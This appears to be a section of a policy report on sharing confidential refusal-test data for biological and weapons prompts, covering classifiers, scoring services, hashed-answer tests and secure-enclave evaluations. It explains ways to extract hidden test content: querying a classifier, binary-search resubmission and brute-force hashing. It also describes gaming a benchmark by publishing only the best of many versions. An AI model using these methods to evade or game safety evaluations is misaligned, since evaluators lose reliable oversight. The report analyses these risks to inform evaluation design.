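A developer can have a language model write prompts for each heading. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may do this with what they receive from each other, and Anthropic did it with the government's nuclear indicators. Whether this would work for biology has to be reasoned out. The model has to be able to recognize a dangerous question on the topic, or it will write questions that a layman could have written. But if it can, its prompts may be as sensitive as those the owner withheld, and the owner has no control over who receives them.

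Wrong labels are probably a bigger problem. Most of the models that SecureBio tested answered every prompt on the anonymous theme. If a developer used one of these models to label its synthetic prompts, the model would probably mark questions on that theme as harmless, and the developer would then train its own model to answer them. Specialists could catch the mistake by reviewing a sample, but a developer that can afford specialists has less need of shared data.

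### A classifier in place of its training examples

An owner can also share a safety classifier trained on its prompts. The recipient can use the classifier to block dangerous requests and to create training data. To create the data, it writes thousands of its own questions and labels them with the classifier, then trains its model on the results. If the questions cover the right topics, the recipient ends up with something close to the labelled dataset the owner kept back.

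An attacker with a copy of the classifier could use the same method, running a long list of topics through it and noting which ones it blocks. The attacker could then recover much of the taxonomy, perhaps including themes the owner had hidden. The owner could instead keep the classifier on its own server and limit the number of queries. But a recipient that wanted to screen its users' questions would then have to send all of them to the owner, which may be a competitor.

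The recipient also has trouble correcting mistakes. If the classifier blocks harmless questions about [PATHOGEN X], the recipient may hear complaints from scientists but can't tell whether the cause is one bad label or a deliberate rule.

Open-weight developers can't make people run a classifier alongside a downloaded model, so they would probably gain more from using the classifier to label training examples. These points are inferred from how classifiers work, and a trial in which one developer lent another its biological classifier would test them better.

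### Services that return only scores

A scoring service keeps the prompts, runs them on a developer's model and returns the results. MLCommons, a nonprofit that produces industry benchmarks, runs one called AILuminate. It publishes an overall safety grade for each system and a grade for each kind of hazard.

AILuminate began with 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons (2026) holds some prompts in reserve and plans to add them when others are no longer useful, for instance because nearly every model passes them. It reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on the BenchRisk rating framework, while the median among 26 benchmarks was 5. MLCommons has an interest in advertising that result, but a private test with spare prompts ought to last longer than a public one.

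Testing a proprietary model this way requires its developer's cooperation, because thousands of dangerous-looking prompts from one account would trigger abuse monitoring. MLCommons therefore makes agreements with developers that authorise the tests. The prompts still reach the developer's servers. This does not happen with open-weight models, which the service can download and run on its own machines.

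Someone can learn something about the prompts from the scores alone. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) describes how to do this with a test that reports only the number of correct answers, by changing one answer, resubmitting and seeing whether the total changes. A developer could do the same with topics. Suppose all its model's failures lie in one of 64 topics. The developer blocks half the topics and resubmits, and if the score rises, the failing topic is in that half. Repeating this finds the topic in six submissions, because 2⁶ = 64. This would help an honest developer find its model's weak spot, but anyone could use the same method to learn what a secret test covers.

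Repeated submissions can also distort the score. Trask and colleagues cite a leading laboratory that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best result. If 27 versions each refuse 70% of dangerous requests on average, the best of them would score about 79% on a test of 100 prompts by chance alone. A scoring service therefore has to limit submissions or publish every result.

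The US standards agency, NIST, started its own testing service in July 2026. Developers volunteer their models for testing on data the developers never see, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. The first three tasks are in image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The service therefore doesn't yet test whether models refuse weapons requests.

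### Tests with hashed answers

Bricman proposed a test that developers could run without a trusted service. The test's owner publishes the questions but replaces each correct answer with its hash, a code computed from the answer. A developer gives the questions to its model, hashes the model's answers in the same way and counts the matches. The published hashes let people confirm answers they already know without showing those answers to anyone else.

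Experts in the subject write the questions and send the hashed answers to an auditor. The auditor sends each question to the other experts, who independently answer it and hash their answers. The auditor then discards questions with too few or conflicting answers. This lets the auditor check that the experts agree without learning the answers.

Because any change in wording changes the hash, each question needs a single exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. The answer must also be obscure, because an attacker can hash a list of guesses and look for a match. Bricman would slow such an attack with a hash that takes about a minute to compute on one processor core. He would also mix the question's text into the hash, so an attacker has to start again for every question.

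At that speed, trying 10,000 chemical names would take about a week on one core but less than two hours on 100 cores. An attacker could save more time by having a language model suggest the most likely names first. Bricman accepts that someone with enough money could recover the answers and aims only to make this more expensive than finding the information elsewhere.

The method suits tests of a model's ability to answer questions correctly. It would not protect refusal data, because it publishes the dangerous question, which is the sensitive part, and conceals only the refusal, which has no exact wording to hash. A developer could still use such a test to find out whether its model can give dangerous information on a topic, and so whether refusals on that topic matter much.

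Bricman also worries that the published questions would draw attention to dangerous subjects. He suggests adding many harmless questions as false leads, but this weakens the test. If only 10% of the questions are dangerous, a model could score 90% while getting every dangerous question wrong. Developers could also lie about their results. Bricman did not report testing the method.

### Secure hardware that hides both the model and the prompts

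A secure enclave is meant to let an evaluator test a proprietary model without the owner handing over its weights or the evaluator handing over its prompts. The enclave is a protected environment on a specially built processor, which encrypts everything in the enclave's memory so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it.

The parties first check what software the enclave is running. The chip produces a signed hash of the software, and each side compares it with the value it expects. The model's owner then uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both over encrypted connections. Each side reviews the code that will run. Either may black out secret parts if a program confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the results to the recipients the parties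 chose, and shuts down.

This protection could fail if the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer worked together, if the chip's secret keys leaked, or if the approved software had a flaw. Earlier secure chips had weaknesses, including some that let attackers infer secrets from a chip's behaviour.

The nonprofit OpenMined tried the idea in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which put neither side's secrets at risk. GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for UK AISI's confidential data. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft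 used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that this trial missed the main goal of protecting real secrets.

A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) reports that outsiders tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, inside an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as subjects such as hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a Singaporean context. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

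Private weapons-related prompts have therefore been run on a company's real model inside an enclave. But they were one part of a general safety test on one of Google's smaller models, and Trask and colleagues published no scores. The trial shows that two organisations can agree to such a test, but it provides little evidence of how well Gemini refuses.

Google owned the model and the cloud computers, and its services verified the enclave's signature. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect everything, but it accepted the arrangement. An evaluator who distrusted Google would want another company's computers and an independent check of the signature. Larger models would need many linked processors, and the designers of the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between them could leak information.

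Refusal tests also require the company to load its filters into the enclave, because an evaluator who tests only the model would miss refusals that come from the filters.

Isaac and colleagues expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. A government could use it to test a model without revealing its questions to the company, though officials would presumably have to approve any use of classified prompts on a commercial cloud.

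### What a small developer learns from scores and from prompts

Suppose a company with 20 employees is about to release an open-weight model and wants to know where it fails. It doesn't need an enclave, because it can give an evaluator the weights it is about to publish anyway. The evaluator has 200 dangerous prompts, 20 on each of ten topics, and the same number of harmless ones. The model refuses 19 of the 20 dangerous prompts on nine of the topics. On the tenth, the storage of [SUBSTANCE X], it refuses only one. Its overall score is

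(9 × 19 + 1) / 200 = 86%

(These numbers are invented.) The developer could receive this score alone, the scores by topic, or the prompts.

| | Overall score | Scores by topic | Labelled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer learns | It refuses 86% of dangerous prompts | It fails on storage | Which questions about storage it gets wrong, and where the boundary lies |
| What it can do next | Compare itself with other models | Block the topic, or find someone to write examples | Train on examples from both sides of the boundary |
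| What the owner gives up | Very little | The names of the topics | The prompts, and their value as a fair test |

A model that refused about 17 of 20 prompts on every topic would also score 86%, so the developer can't tell from the total whether the model has one serious gap or many small ones. In practice, four Claude models each refused more than 94% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts overall but answered up to 83% of those on the anonymous theme. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a headline figure of 88.9% for harmful requests refused or redirected, but Beam's figures for biological and chemical weapons are lower.

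Scores by topic show the developer that the gap is in storage, as long as the topics are narrow enough. AILuminate puts all chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons into one category, so the developer would see only a mediocre grade for weapons. If the owner kept the topic's name secret, the developer would know only that it had a bad gap and would still have to search for it.

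An owner can also divide the scores in other ways, such as by type of prompt, without releasing any prompts. When Marshall and colleagues compared models prompt by prompt, 61% of the variation reflected how often each model refused. Another 10% was related to whether the prompts were practical or conceptual, and Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual ones. A developer could use separate scores for the two types to see whether its model was refusing too many conceptual prompts. But each division leaves fewer prompts per score, which makes the scores noisier.

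Even when the developer knows that storage is the problem, it has no examples to train on. The quickest fix is to make the model refuse every question about storing [SUBSTANCE X]. On the next test, the model would refuse all 20 dangerous prompts, but it might answer only 2 of the 20 harmless ones, because it would also refuse questions from warehouse safety officers. The developer could tell from the scores that the model refuses too much, but not which harmless questions it should answer. It could adjust what the model refuses and resubmit it until the scores improved, but with only 20 prompts on each side, it would soon be fitting the model to chance variation in the scores.

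If the developer saw the prompts, it might discover that its model answers questions about quantities because all its training examples were about methods. A few prompts from each side of the boundary, with a reason for each label, could be enough for the developer to write the rest itself. But the developer would have seen part of the test, so its model's later scores on those prompts would mean little.

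The owner can avoid this by giving developers some prompts and keeping others for scoring. AILuminate similarly separates its practice prompts from its hidden ones. A biology dataset would have to be much larger than BioTIER for this to work. BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts cover 24 themes, an average of six each, so an equal split would leave about three per theme for developers and three for scoring.
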